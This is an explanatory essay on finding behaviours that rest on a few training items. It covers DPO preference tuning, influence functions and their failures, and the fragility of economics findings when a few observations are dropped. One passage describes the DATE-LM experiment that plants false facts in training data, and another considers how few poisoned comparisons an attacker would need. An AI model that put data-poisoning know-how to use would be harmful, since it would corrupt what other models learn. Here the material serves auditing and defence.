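# Finding learned behaviours that rest on only a few training comparisons

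## What it means for a behaviour to rest on a few comparisons

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then usually train them on examples of good answers, and after that on judgements about which of two answers is better. This last stage, called preference tuning, has a large effect on how a chatbot treats its users, including how often it refuses requests, how long its answers are and whether it flatters them. The datasets often hold tens or hundreds of thousands of judgements, but a behaviour learned from them may depend on only three or four rather than on a broad pattern. In that case, one labeller's slip could have created the behaviour, or a clean-up script could remove it, without anyone noticing.

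Finding such behaviours is a problem in data attribution, the branch of machine learning that estimates how much each training item contributed to what a model does. Stating the problem exactly requires some mathematics of preference tuning.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference data is made up of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers sample both responses from a model already trained on good answers, and a human labeller picks one. We write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the winning response and $y_l$ for the losing one.

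Most methods connect these labels to a model through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, usually called its reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

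Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 3 means 95% and a gap of 5 means 99.3%. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the probability, so the zero level of the reward is arbitrary for each prompt (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

One way to use the comparisons is to train a reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising

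$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

over $n$ comparisons. This is logistic regression on differences in reward. Developers then let the language model generate responses, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to raise the average score. A penalty of strength $\beta$ discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference model, which is the language model as it stood before preference tuning.

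Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: under that drift penalty, the best possible language model $\pi$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Turned round, this expresses the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels whenever one response competes with another. What remains is the implicit reward margin of a comparison,

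$$m_\theta = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]$$

and the DPO loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$ over the comparisons. The margin is positive when tuning has moved the model towards the winner, relative to the loser, and negative when it has moved the other way.

The gradient of this loss (its slope with respect to each of the model's parameters $\theta$) shows how much each comparison contributes to a step of training:

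$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\Big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,i}|x_i) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,i}|x_i)\Big)$$

The large bracket on the right is the direction that makes the winner more probable and the loser less so. The factor $1-\sigma(m_i)$ sets how strongly the comparison pushes in that direction. It is 0.95 at a margin of −3, where the model orders the comparison wrongly, 0.5 at a margin of 0, and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. A comparison that the model already gets right by a wide margin therefore contributes almost nothing.

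That last number describes only the next step of training, so it doesn't show that the comparison is unimportant. The margin may be wide because the comparison was in the data from the start, and without it the margin might never have widened. Influence functions, discussed below, have the same limitation because they measure a comparison's effect only at the end of training, not over the whole of it.

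### Behaviours, support sets and support size

Here, a behaviour is a quantity $\varphi(\theta)$ measured on the trained model, together with a threshold $\tau$. For example, suppose a developer asks a chatbot 200 questions about identifying wild mushrooms and counts how often it declines to name a species and refers the user to a local expert. The behaviour is present if the chatbot does both at least half the time.

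Whether a behaviour appears can also depend on chance in training. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that two runs on an identical dataset can yield different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data may vary. If the refusal rate were 52% in one run and 47% in the next, the mushroom behaviour would appear and vanish with no change in the data. A sensible measure is therefore the average over several runs, written $\Phi(D)$ for a dataset $D$, with a crossing of the threshold treated as real only if it exceeds the variation between runs. The average can still miss some effects of the data. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but sharply widened the spread between runs.

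With that settled, a support set is a set of training items $S$ whose removal before training makes the behaviour disappear:

$$\Phi(D) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(D \setminus S) < \tau$$

The support size is the number of items in the smallest support set. *Datamodels* (2022) studied a direct forerunner of this measure, the smallest number of training images whose removal would make a classifier mislabel a given picture.

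It is easier to show that a behaviour's support size is small than to show that it is large. One successful leave-k-out test, in which someone removes $k$ items and retrains, establishes that the support size is at most $k$. Showing that it is larger than $k$ requires ruling out every set of $k$ items, and a dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains about 167 trillion sets of three. Any practical method therefore has to guess which subset is worst and then test that guess.

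Some behaviours have no support set in the preference data. The model may have shown the behaviour before preference tuning began, so removing every comparison would leave it in place. Other behaviours have a support set that nobody could find by looking for relevant comparisons. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) study what small language models learn from their original training text, and consider only properties that a filter can isolate and that particular examples display. They call this an idealisation, since a model may learn a property from many examples, none of which displays it. Their test of whether a property comes from the examples the filter selects would also suit preference data. They train one model on all the data and another without those examples, then require the first to score a correct sentence above all its incorrect counterparts and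 the second to fail to do so.

### Removing items and adding them

Saying that a behaviour depends on certain comparisons can mean that removing them would end it (they are necessary given the rest of the data) or that adding them to data that lacked them would create it (they are sufficient given the rest). Support size measures only whether the comparisons are necessary.

The two can come apart even in a very simple case. Imagine six identical comparisons, any three of which would be enough to teach the mushroom refusal. Adding three to a dataset with none creates the behaviour. Removing three from the full six does nothing, because three remain. It takes the removal of four to end it, so the support size is 4 although three items suffice. A person who tested the six one at a time, or even three at a time, would conclude that none of them mattered. (Redundancy of this kind is among the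 main reasons that influence goes undetected.)

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes an experiment that bears on both sufficiency and necessity. Its training data contains planted falsehoods, such as items that replace Italy with Canada, so that a sentence about where the cheese caciocavallo comes from ends with "Canada". The experiment tests whether the trained model then gives "Canada" for other questions whose true answer is Italy, such as where the confectioner Pietro Ferrero died. Seeing such false answers after planting the items bears on sufficiency. To test necessity, the experimenters removed the ten items per entity that each attribution method ranked highest, retrained the model, and averaged the results over five runs. This lowered the rate of false answers more than removing the items picked by simpler baselines. But a lower rate doesn't mean the behaviour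 is gone, so whether the removed items count as a support set depends on the threshold chosen.

Sufficiency matters most to someone worried about poisoned data, who wants to know how few comparisons an attacker would need to add. Necessity is more useful to someone auditing an existing model, because the dataset is fixed and the auditor is worried that some small part of it is wrong.

### Thin coverage and narrow majorities

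A behaviour can end up with a small support size in at least two ways, and they look quite different in the data.

The simpler is thin coverage. Out of 100,000 comparisons, only three concern mushroom identification, and in all three the labeller chose the cautious response. Suppose that any one of them would have been enough to teach the refusal, and that nothing else in the dataset pushes the model either way. Removing all three ends the behaviour, and removing two doesn't, so the support size is 3, or 0.003% of the data. (If the model had needed all three to learn the lesson, the support size would be 1.)

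*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem about the extreme case. If a response never appears in the comparisons, a step of DPO training leaves its probability unchanged. The theorem assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately. In a real network all responses share the same parameters, so training on other cautious answers, about medicines or electrical wiring, might well carry over to answers about mushrooms. Having few comparisons on a topic therefore produces a small support size only where this generalisation is weak. Counting the comparisons that mention the topic won't show whether it is weak.

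A behaviour can rest on a few comparisons even when many comparisons involve it, if the majority favouring it is narrow. Suppose 203 comparisons set a response with some trait, say an opening compliment to the user, against the same response without it, and labellers preferred the compliment 103 times and the plain version 100 times. Removing four of the 103 reverses the majority, to 99 against 100. Any four will do, so there are 4,421,275 support sets of the smallest size, and no single comparison is indispensable.

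Reversing a narrow majority in the data barely changes the reward model, but the optimisation that follows can turn that small change into a large change in behaviour. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 103 against 100 implies a reward gap of $\ln(1.03)$, about 0.030, and a 50.7% chance that the compliment wins. After the four comparisons are removed, the gap is −0.010 and the chance is 49.7%. A reward model that changed this little would look the same to anyone who inspected it. The effect on the language model can be calculated from the formula for the best model under the drift penalty, assuming the reference model produced the two versions equally often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned model gives the compliment 57% of the time before the removal and 47% after. With $\beta = 0.01$, a much weaker penalty, it does so 95% of the time before and 27% after. A system that always picked the higher-scoring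 response would go from always giving the compliment to never giving it. The support size of a narrow majority therefore depends on the whole training procedure as well as the data, and stronger optimisation makes the same four comparisons matter more.

### Deriving the influence function

Retraining for every candidate set takes far too much compute, so researchers try to predict the result instead. The classic tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s to see which observations most affected a fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The derivation has three steps.

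The first is to give each item an adjustable weight. Let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the loss on a training item $z$, let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $n$ items, and let the fitted parameters be those that minimise

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training. At $\epsilon = -1/n$ the item's contribution cancels out, which is the same as leaving it out. Values in between reduce the item's weight without removing it.

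Next comes the question of how the fitted parameters move as the weight moves. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell(z,\theta) = 0$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives that records how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Therefore

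$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$$

The last step carries this over to the behaviour by the chain rule: the behaviour changes with the parameters, and the parameters change with the weight. Multiplying by $-1/n$, the change in weight that corresponds to removal, gives the estimate

$$\varphi(\theta_{\text{without } z}) - \varphi(\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\varphi(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z,\theta)$$

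This number is the item's influence score for the behaviour. (Some works leave out the $1/n$ or flip the sign.) The gradient $\nabla\ell$ is the item's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training items. In directions that affect the loss on few of those items, the total loss is flat, and the same pull moves the parameters further. The gradient $\nabla\varphi$ picks out the movement that affects the behaviour. Since $\varphi$ has to be smooth, it is usually something like the log-probability of a refusal rather than a count of refusals. The formula doesn't use the threshold.

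Applying this to preference tuning only requires inserting the right loss. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for reward models, and *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does it for DPO. In both, a comparison's score contains the factor $1-\sigma(m)$ from its gradient, so comparisons the model has learned well tend to get small scores.

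In the toy example about compliments, each of the 103 favourable comparisons has an influence of 1/103, or about 0.0097, on the reward gap. Removing four of them should therefore lower the gap from 0.030 to −0.009. The true value after refitting is −0.010, so the estimate is close and gets the reversal right. No individual score stands out, because all 103 are equal and small. A search for small support sets can still detect the narrow majority, because the scores are large compared with the distance to the threshold.

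For the mushrooms, suppose one parameter of the reward model determines the margin and only the three comparisons depend on it. A mild penalty on large parameters keeps the fitted margin finite, at $m = 5$. At this optimum, the pull of the three comparisons exactly balances the penalty, and the formula for their combined influence on the margin reduces to $m/(1+m\,\sigma(m))$, which is 0.84. The influence function therefore estimates that removing all three would lower the margin from 5 to 4.16, leaving the cautious answer with a 98% probability of being preferred. Actual retraining without them would reduce the margin to 0 and the probability to 50%. The estimate is wrong because it extrapolates linearly from a point where the loss is nearly flat and misses how much steeper the loss is at smaller margins.

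The scores are the wrong size, but they still rank the three comparisons first, since theirs are positive and all others are zero. In a large model, the three can easily lose that lead. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which removes the correction for resistance. Each mushroom comparison then keeps only its factor of 0.0067, and an unrelated comparison at a margin of 0 would outscore it if its gradient overlapped with the mushroom comparison's by as little as 1.4%.

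### The assumptions, and which of them neural networks break

The derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) explains that without this assumption, a given weight $\epsilon$ need not correspond to a single set of fitted parameters, so there is no definite function to differentiate. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters satisfies the assumption, as would a reward model if developers trained only its last layer on fixed features. Neural networks with all layers trained do not, because their losses have many low points. Their Hessian may also have flat directions, in which case the inverse doesn't exist, or downward-curving ones, in which the inverse makes no sense as resistance. The standard fix is to add a small constant, called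 damping, to the Hessian's diagonal, which makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates.

A second assumption is that training has reached the optimum, where the gradient is zero. Developers usually stop earlier, to save computation or avoid overfitting. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) note in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that some of the change after removing an item and training again then comes from the extra training rather than the removal.

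The derivation also assumes that the change is small. For one comparison in 100,000 the change in weight is tiny, but the mushroom example showed that a tiny change in weight can still change the behaviour a lot. This can happen even without a neural network, since the example used a convex model at its optimum. A group's score is usually the sum of its members' scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the straight-line approximation, not from retraining itself, so the sum is inaccurate when items overlap, as near-duplicates do.

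Bae and colleagues found that influence functions for a neural network closely match the effect of removing an item while holding the model's predictions near those it already makes. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) accordingly treats the scores as a measure of how strongly a trained model responds to extra weight on an item, rather than as a forecast of retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive the same formula without assuming convexity, as an approximation to tracing an item's effect through a long training run. Support size depends on how a model that never saw the items would behave, which none of these results quite measures. A behaviour could survive a small change to a finished model even if it would never have arisen without those items, so influence scores are better used to choose which items to remove than to measure the effect of removing them.

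### Why a small support size matters

The most obvious danger is a wrong label. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of noisy labels in several public preference datasets, from 3.58% in HelpSteer to 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP. The higher figures probably mix plain mistakes with honest disagreement, which *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues should be distinguished, but either can decide a behaviour that rests on three comparisons. If errors were independent, the chance that at least two of the three labels were wrong would be about 0.4% at the HelpSteer rate and 34% at the HH-RLHF rate. With 300 comparisons instead of three, the chance of a wrong majority would be well under one in ten thousand even at the HH-RLHF rate. Behaviours with a small support size lack this protection against random error. A flipped label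 also does more damage than a missing one, because it subtracts a comparison from one side and adds it to the other. Reversing the 103-to-100 majority takes four removals but only two flips.

Errors can also be systematic. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, major public preference datasets either have a single annotator for each item or merge several opinions into one label. If one person labelled all three mushroom comparisons, perhaps in one sitting, the behaviour reflects that person's view, which may not even be settled. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person in PRISM, a collection of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The median annotator gave scores that differed by 15 points or more on over half of those pairs. At the level of whole datasets, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and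 colleagues which found that who the annotators are and how their disagreements are handled can change what a model learns.

Developers also routinely filter out comparisons that look noisy, repetitive or uninformative. Zhang and colleagues' selection rule keeps between 50% and 64% of the data, and on average it improved the tuned models' win rate by 13.58% over training on everything. A filter that dropped half of the comparisons at random would remove all three about mushrooms one time in eight. A filter that selects by content might remove all three much more often, because comparisons on the same subject tend to look alike and be dropped together. The loss would hardly affect an average win rate over general prompts.

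Koh and Liang deliberately created a behaviour by filtering training data. They used logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, from about 20,000 records with 127 features each. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, and the model trained on the remaining data misclassified many children in the test set. Inspecting the fitted model didn't expose the cause, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. Influence scores did expose it, because for a misclassified child picked at random, the four remaining children scored 30 to 40 times as high as the next most influential patients. The behaviour came from thin coverage in a convex model, where one would expect influence scores to work well. No ordinary review would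 have reached those four records among 20,000.

A small support size isn't itself a fault. Few people ask chatbots to identify mushrooms, so a dataset may contain only three comparisons on the subject, and all three may be right. Filtering out every behaviour with a small support size would remove much of what a model has learned about unusual situations, where a careful answer often matters. A large support size doesn't guarantee quality either, since thousands of labellers may share a preference for long answers. But when the support size is small, the behaviour is only as good as a handful of labels, and it could be lost by accident in the next version of the dataset. A developer can read three comparisons in a few minutes and, if they are right, collect more like them.

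## Economic findings that change when a few observations are dropped

Small support sets are easier to find in economic studies than in language models. The model is often a single regression that takes a fraction of a second to refit, so researchers can quickly test a guess about which observations matter. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a search method for this setting and found that dropping less than 1% of the data could reverse the results of several economics papers. Besides bad data, they were concerned that surveyors fail to reach some households and that governments apply a study's findings to people who differ somewhat from its sample. Either problem could overturn a conclusion that depends on ten households.

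### Searching for the worst few observations

Let $\varphi(D)$ be an estimate from a dataset $D$ of $N$ observations, such as the average effect of a loan on a household's profit. Broderick and colleagues ask how far the estimate could fall if someone dropped the worst possible fraction $\alpha$ of the data:

$$\Psi_\alpha = \max_{|S|\,\le\,\alpha N}\big[\varphi(D)-\varphi(D\setminus S)\big]$$

They call this the Maximum Influence Perturbation, and the set $S$ that achieves it the Most Influential Set. (To study a rise instead, one reverses the sign of $\varphi$.) They also look for the smallest $\alpha$ that can move the estimate by a given amount $\Delta$. When $\Delta$ is the distance to the threshold, this $\alpha$ times $N$ is the support size.

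As with preference data, there are far too many subsets to try, even when each refit takes almost no time. Giordano, Meager and Broderick (2022), in a talk also called *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, counted about $1.5 \times 10^{51}$ ways to drop 15 observations out of 16,560. Refitting for every one would take $4.8 \times 10^{40}$ years at a thousandth of a second each.

The proposed shortcut is to give each observation an influence score $s_i$, here the estimated fall in $\varphi$ if that observation were dropped, and to assume that the effect of dropping several observations is the sum of their scores. The worst set of $k$ observations is then the $k$ with the highest positive scores. The analyst sorts the scores, adds them from the top until the total exceeds $\Delta$, then drops those observations and refits the model. Broderick and colleagues call the estimated worst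 change the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, or AMIP. The whole procedure takes one ordinary analysis, $N$ quick calculations, a sort and the refit.

In a made-up example, ten shopkeepers receive loans and their weekly profits change by 32, 14, 9, 2, −1, −3, −4, −5, −6 and −8 dollars, an average gain of $3. For an average, an observation's influence score is the observation minus the average, divided by the number of observations. The first three scores are 2.9, 1.1 and 0.6, and the other seven are negative. The average must fall by more than $3 to become a loss. The first score is too small, but the first two add up to 4.0, so the procedure drops those two shopkeepers and predicts an average of −$1.00. The actual average of the remaining eight is −$2.00, which confirms the reversal.

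But the support size is 1, not 2, because removing only the first shopkeeper changes the average to −$0.22. The scores predicted +$0.10 because they divide by ten, while the exact calculation divides by nine. An analyst who allowed only one removal and trusted the prediction would have wrongly called the finding robust.

The refit is a leave-k-out test, so if it produces the change, it proves that dropping the set is enough, however crude the scores that suggested it. A failed refit rules out only that set. Sometimes all the positive scores together add up to less than $\Delta$, and Broderick and colleagues then report that the approximation found no way to make the change. They warn against reading this literally, since dropping enough data can change almost any estimate.

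### Microcredit in seven countries

Broderick and colleagues reanalysed seven randomised trials of microcredit, which is small-scale lending to people whom banks rarely serve. Each trial took place in a different country. For each one, they compared average business profit between households with and without better access to loans. None of the seven estimates was statistically significant, meaning that none was more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to random sampling. The table shows how many households the procedure dropped to make each change, and the refits confirmed every change.

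| Trial | Estimated effect (standard error) | Dropped to change the sign | Dropped to make it significant | Dropped for a significant effect of opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 | 1 | 40 |
| Ethiopia | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 | 45 | 66 |
| India | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 | 1 | 32 |
| Mexico | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Mongolia | −0.3 (0.2) | 16 | 2 | 38 |
| Morocco | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 | 2 | 30 |
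| Philippines | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 | 4 | 58 |

The Mexican trial, by Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman, was the largest, with 16,560 observations. The estimated effect was a statistically insignificant loss of $4.55 per household every two weeks, adjusted for local prices. Based on one household's score, dropping it would raise the estimate by $4.95, and refitting without it gave a gain of $0.40. Dropping fewer than 0.1% of the households can make the result significant in either direction: removing 14 gives a loss of $10.96, while removing a different 15 gives a gain of $7.03.

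The fact that dropping a single household changes the sign of the estimate matters less than it may seem. The estimate was −4.55 with a standard error of 5.88, so its sign was already very uncertain and nobody should have relied on it. Broderick and colleagues also show that, once the sample is large enough, any finding of "no significant effect" can be overturned by dropping a small fraction of the observations.

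Their analysis of the Oregon Medicaid experiment is harder to dismiss. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to offer places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed the applicants a year later. They estimated that coverage raised the share of people who didn't rate their health as poor by 9.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8. The estimate is more than five standard errors from zero, yet dropping 155 people, 0.66% of the sample, reversed its sign. Dropping 219 turned it into a statistically significant harm. For another outcome, the number of days on which poor health didn't interfere with usual activities, dropping ten people made a significant benefit insignificant.

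Some other results held up much better. In a study of Progresa, a Mexican programme of cash grants, reversing the estimated effect on poor households' consumption in the last period studied required dropping 697 observations, or 6.6% of the relevant sample. But the estimated effect on their ineligible neighbours lost statistical significance after three observations were dropped.

### Signal, noise and standard errors

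Why are some results so much more sensitive than others? Broderick and colleagues' answer is a ratio of signal to noise. The signal is $\Delta$, the distance the estimate must move to change the conclusion. The noise $\sigma$ measures the overall size of the influence scores, with $\sigma^2 = N\sum_i s_i^2$. Dropping the worst fraction $\alpha$ moves the estimate by about $\sigma T_\alpha$, where $T_\alpha$ depends on the shape of the distribution of scores. The conclusion changes when

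$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} \le T_\alpha$$

For $\alpha = 1\%$, $T_\alpha$ is 0.0266 if the scores follow a normal distribution, and it can never exceed 0.0995.

The standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, comes from the same noise but shrinks as the sample grows, whereas $\sigma T_\alpha$ doesn't. Suppose $\sigma = 1$, the scores are normal and there are a million observations. The standard error is then 0.001, so an estimate of 0.02 is 20 standard errors from zero. But dropping the worst 1% of observations would move the estimate by 0.0266 and reverse its sign. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the model or the data.

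Outliers matter because they add to the noise. For the robust standard errors that economists often use, the squared standard error is the sum of the squared scores, so the one Mexican household with a score of 4.95 accounts for about 70% of it. But removing outliers doesn't guarantee a robust result. The Progresa researchers had already excluded households with very high consumption, all of them ineligible, and the result for ineligible households was still fragile.

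In the example with a million observations, the worst 1% is 10,000 observations. The same mathematics is more reassuring for a support size of three or four. Since $T_\alpha$ is at most $\sqrt{\alpha}$, dropping $k$ observations can move the estimate by at most $\sqrt{k}$ standard errors, as long as the scores predict the refit well. A result five standard errors from its threshold would then need at least 25 removals to cross it. A result with a support size of three either lies within about 1.7 standard errors of the threshold, like the narrow majority for compliments, or has scores that badly underestimate the effect of removal, as they did for the mushroom comparisons.

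Broderick and colleagues want researchers to be more careful about applying sensitive results elsewhere, not to discard them. Giordano and colleagues give the example of a farmer who needs 170 bushels an acre to make a profit and harvests 200. The farmer has made a profit whether or not it came from a few exceptional plots, but the difference matters a good deal if the farmer is about to recommend the same methods to a distant friend.

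### Where the scores go wrong

In nearly all of these applications, refitting produced the predicted change. The clearest exception was a more complex model of the microcredit data, with a parameter for how much the effect of loans varies between countries. Broderick and colleagues looked for the 0.5% of observations whose removal would reduce this variation the most. The scores predicted that its logarithm would fall from −3.10 to −4.97, but it rose to −1.60. The estimated variation was already close to zero, its lowest possible value, where the straight-line approximation was inaccurate.

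AMIP can also fail in the simplest regressions. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 points around a line with slope −1 and added one point a million units away in both x and y. This point pulls the fitted slope to almost exactly +1, and removing it returns the slope to −1. When they used AMIP to find the point whose removal would change the slope most, it returned one of the original 1,000, and dropping that point left the slope at 0.999.

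The cause is similar to the mushroom problem. In linear regression an observation's score is proportional to its residual, the gap between its actual value and the fitted line. The distant point pulls the line so close to itself that its residual, and therefore its score, is almost zero. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the exact effect of removing one observation is its score divided by $1-h$, where $h$ is its leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the observation pulls the fitted line towards itself. At a leverage of 0.01 the score is about 1% too small, and at 0.99 it is too small by a factor of 100.

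Correcting for leverage makes every single-item effect exact, but those effects still don't add up. When several observations support the same result, each can hide the importance of the others, which statisticians call masking. Hu and colleagues work out the case of $c$ identical copies of an observation:

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

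The ratio always exceeds $c$ and grows without bound as $h$ approaches $1/c$. They use this to construct datasets in which picking the items with the largest individual effects misses the worst set.

Eight points are enough for a counterexample of this kind: two copies of A at (5, 6), two of B at (1, 12) and four of C at (1, −7). The least-squares line through the origin has a slope equal to the sum of $xy$ divided by the sum of $x^2$, which is 56/56 = 1. The question is whether dropping two points can make the slope negative.

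| Points dropped | Slope after refitting |
|---|---|
| none | 1.00 |
| one A | 0.84 |
| one B | 0.80 |
| both Bs | 0.59 |
| one A and one B | 0.47 |
| both As | −0.67 |

Each B has a larger individual effect than each A, so an analyst who ranks points by their exact individual effects drops both Bs and finds a slope of 0.59. Dropping both As instead would have reversed the slope's sign. Each A has a leverage of 25/56, or 0.45, and the formula gives a ratio of 10.3, so removing both As has over ten times the effect of removing one, because a single remaining A keeps the fitted line almost where it was.

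The uncorrected influence scores do even worse here. They are 0.20 for each B, 0.09 for each A, and negative for the Cs. The positive scores sum to 0.57, less than the fall of 1 required, so the sort-and-add procedure finds no set of any size that would reverse the sign, even though dropping two of the eight points reverses it.

Hu and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, which they call cancellation. Two observations may each have a large effect when removed alone, yet removing both has less effect than removing just one. A ranking may therefore select both when removing only the first would have changed the result more.

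Masking occurs in real data too. Huang and colleagues examined a regression relating the activity of two genes across 65,539 data points from a study of the mouse brain, and found that dropping the right 172 points reverses the sign of the relationship. Even when AMIP was allowed to drop up to 656 points, almost four times as many, the refitted slope was still clearly positive. In a sample of 340 houses in Ames, Iowa, three houses with swimming pools determined whether pool area appeared to raise or lower the sale price, and AMIP missed that set as well. Refitting the regressions without the points AMIP selected did not reveal either failure, so an analyst who followed the whole procedure would still have called the results robust.

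### Rescoring after each removal

The main remedy is to drop the single most influential observation, refit the model, rescore the remaining observations, and repeat. Removing one member of a group leaves the influence of the others less masked, so their scores rise. Huang and colleagues tested a version, proposed by Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma, that computes the exact effect of removing each remaining observation at every step. Of the seven methods they compared, only this one passed all their tests, including those on the gene and housing data.

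Rescoring can fail. Among the eight points above, it first drops a B, which has the largest individual effect. It then drops an A, which brings the slope to 0.47 and uses up its two removals. Hu and colleagues prove that rescoring finds the worst pair in their cancellation setting, but only if the most influential single observation belongs to that pair. In the example it doesn't, and rescoring never puts back a dropped point. Removing the other A as well would take the slope to −3.2, so an analyst who kept going would learn that the result is fragile but put the support size at 3 instead of 2. Huang and colleagues consider this error tolerable, since a result that depends on three observations in 10,000 would worry a researcher almost as much as one that depends on two.

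The running time of exact rescoring depends on how long the model takes to fit. On a simulated regression with 75,000 observations and 50 variables, AMIP took 0.03 seconds and exact rescoring took 75.5 seconds, about 2,500 times as long. Exact rescoring was this fast because linear regression has a formula that gives the exact effect of each removal without refitting. Most other models must be retrained once for every remaining item at every step. With 100,000 comparisons, choosing three to remove would take about 300,000 training runs.

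A faster variant recomputes influence scores after each removal, so it needs only one new fit per step. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it overcame masking but still missed the single distant point, whose score is close to zero from the start. Hu and colleagues applied the same idea to a small neural network trained on 5,000 images of handwritten digits. They used five copies of the network to average out the randomness of training, dropped five images at a time, and restarted training from the previous networks instead of from scratch. Rescoring found more influential sets than a single ranking did, but the experiment took about 28 hours for 50 test images, or roughly half an hour per prediction to choose up to 50 removals.

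Another option, suggested by Hu and colleagues, is to add a second-order term for interactions between pairs of observations. This captures some of the effect of near-duplicates, but finding the best set then requires solving a difficult optimisation problem instead of sorting. Huang and colleagues also recommend plotting the data, since the points that make AMIP fail in their examples lie far from the rest. That works for a regression with one or two variables, but preference comparisons have no obvious axes on which to plot them.

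None of these searches can prove that a result is robust. For linear regression, Huang and colleagues point to separate algorithms that guarantee a minimum number of observations that must be dropped to change the result, but don't identify which observations matter. Those guarantees rely on the mathematics of least squares and don't apply to neural networks.

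## The smallest set of training examples behind one prediction

Economists ask whether a few observations decide a study's conclusion. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) asked whether removing a few training examples would change a single prediction by a text classifier. They wanted to help people contest automated decisions. If a student's low grade from an automated grader depends on one training essay that is mislabelled or irrelevant, the student has grounds to contest it. Their basic method is close to the sort-and-add procedure of Broderick and colleagues, which they learned about only from reviewers.

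They trained logistic regression models on five tasks: whether a film review is positive, whether a tweet is positive, whether an essay ranks in the top tenth, whether a text expresses joy or sadness, and whether a post is hate speech. The training sets had between 6,920 and 18,000 items. The models took as input either word counts or numerical summaries of each text produced by BERT, a language model from 2018. Because the training loss is convex, influence functions should work about as well here as anywhere.

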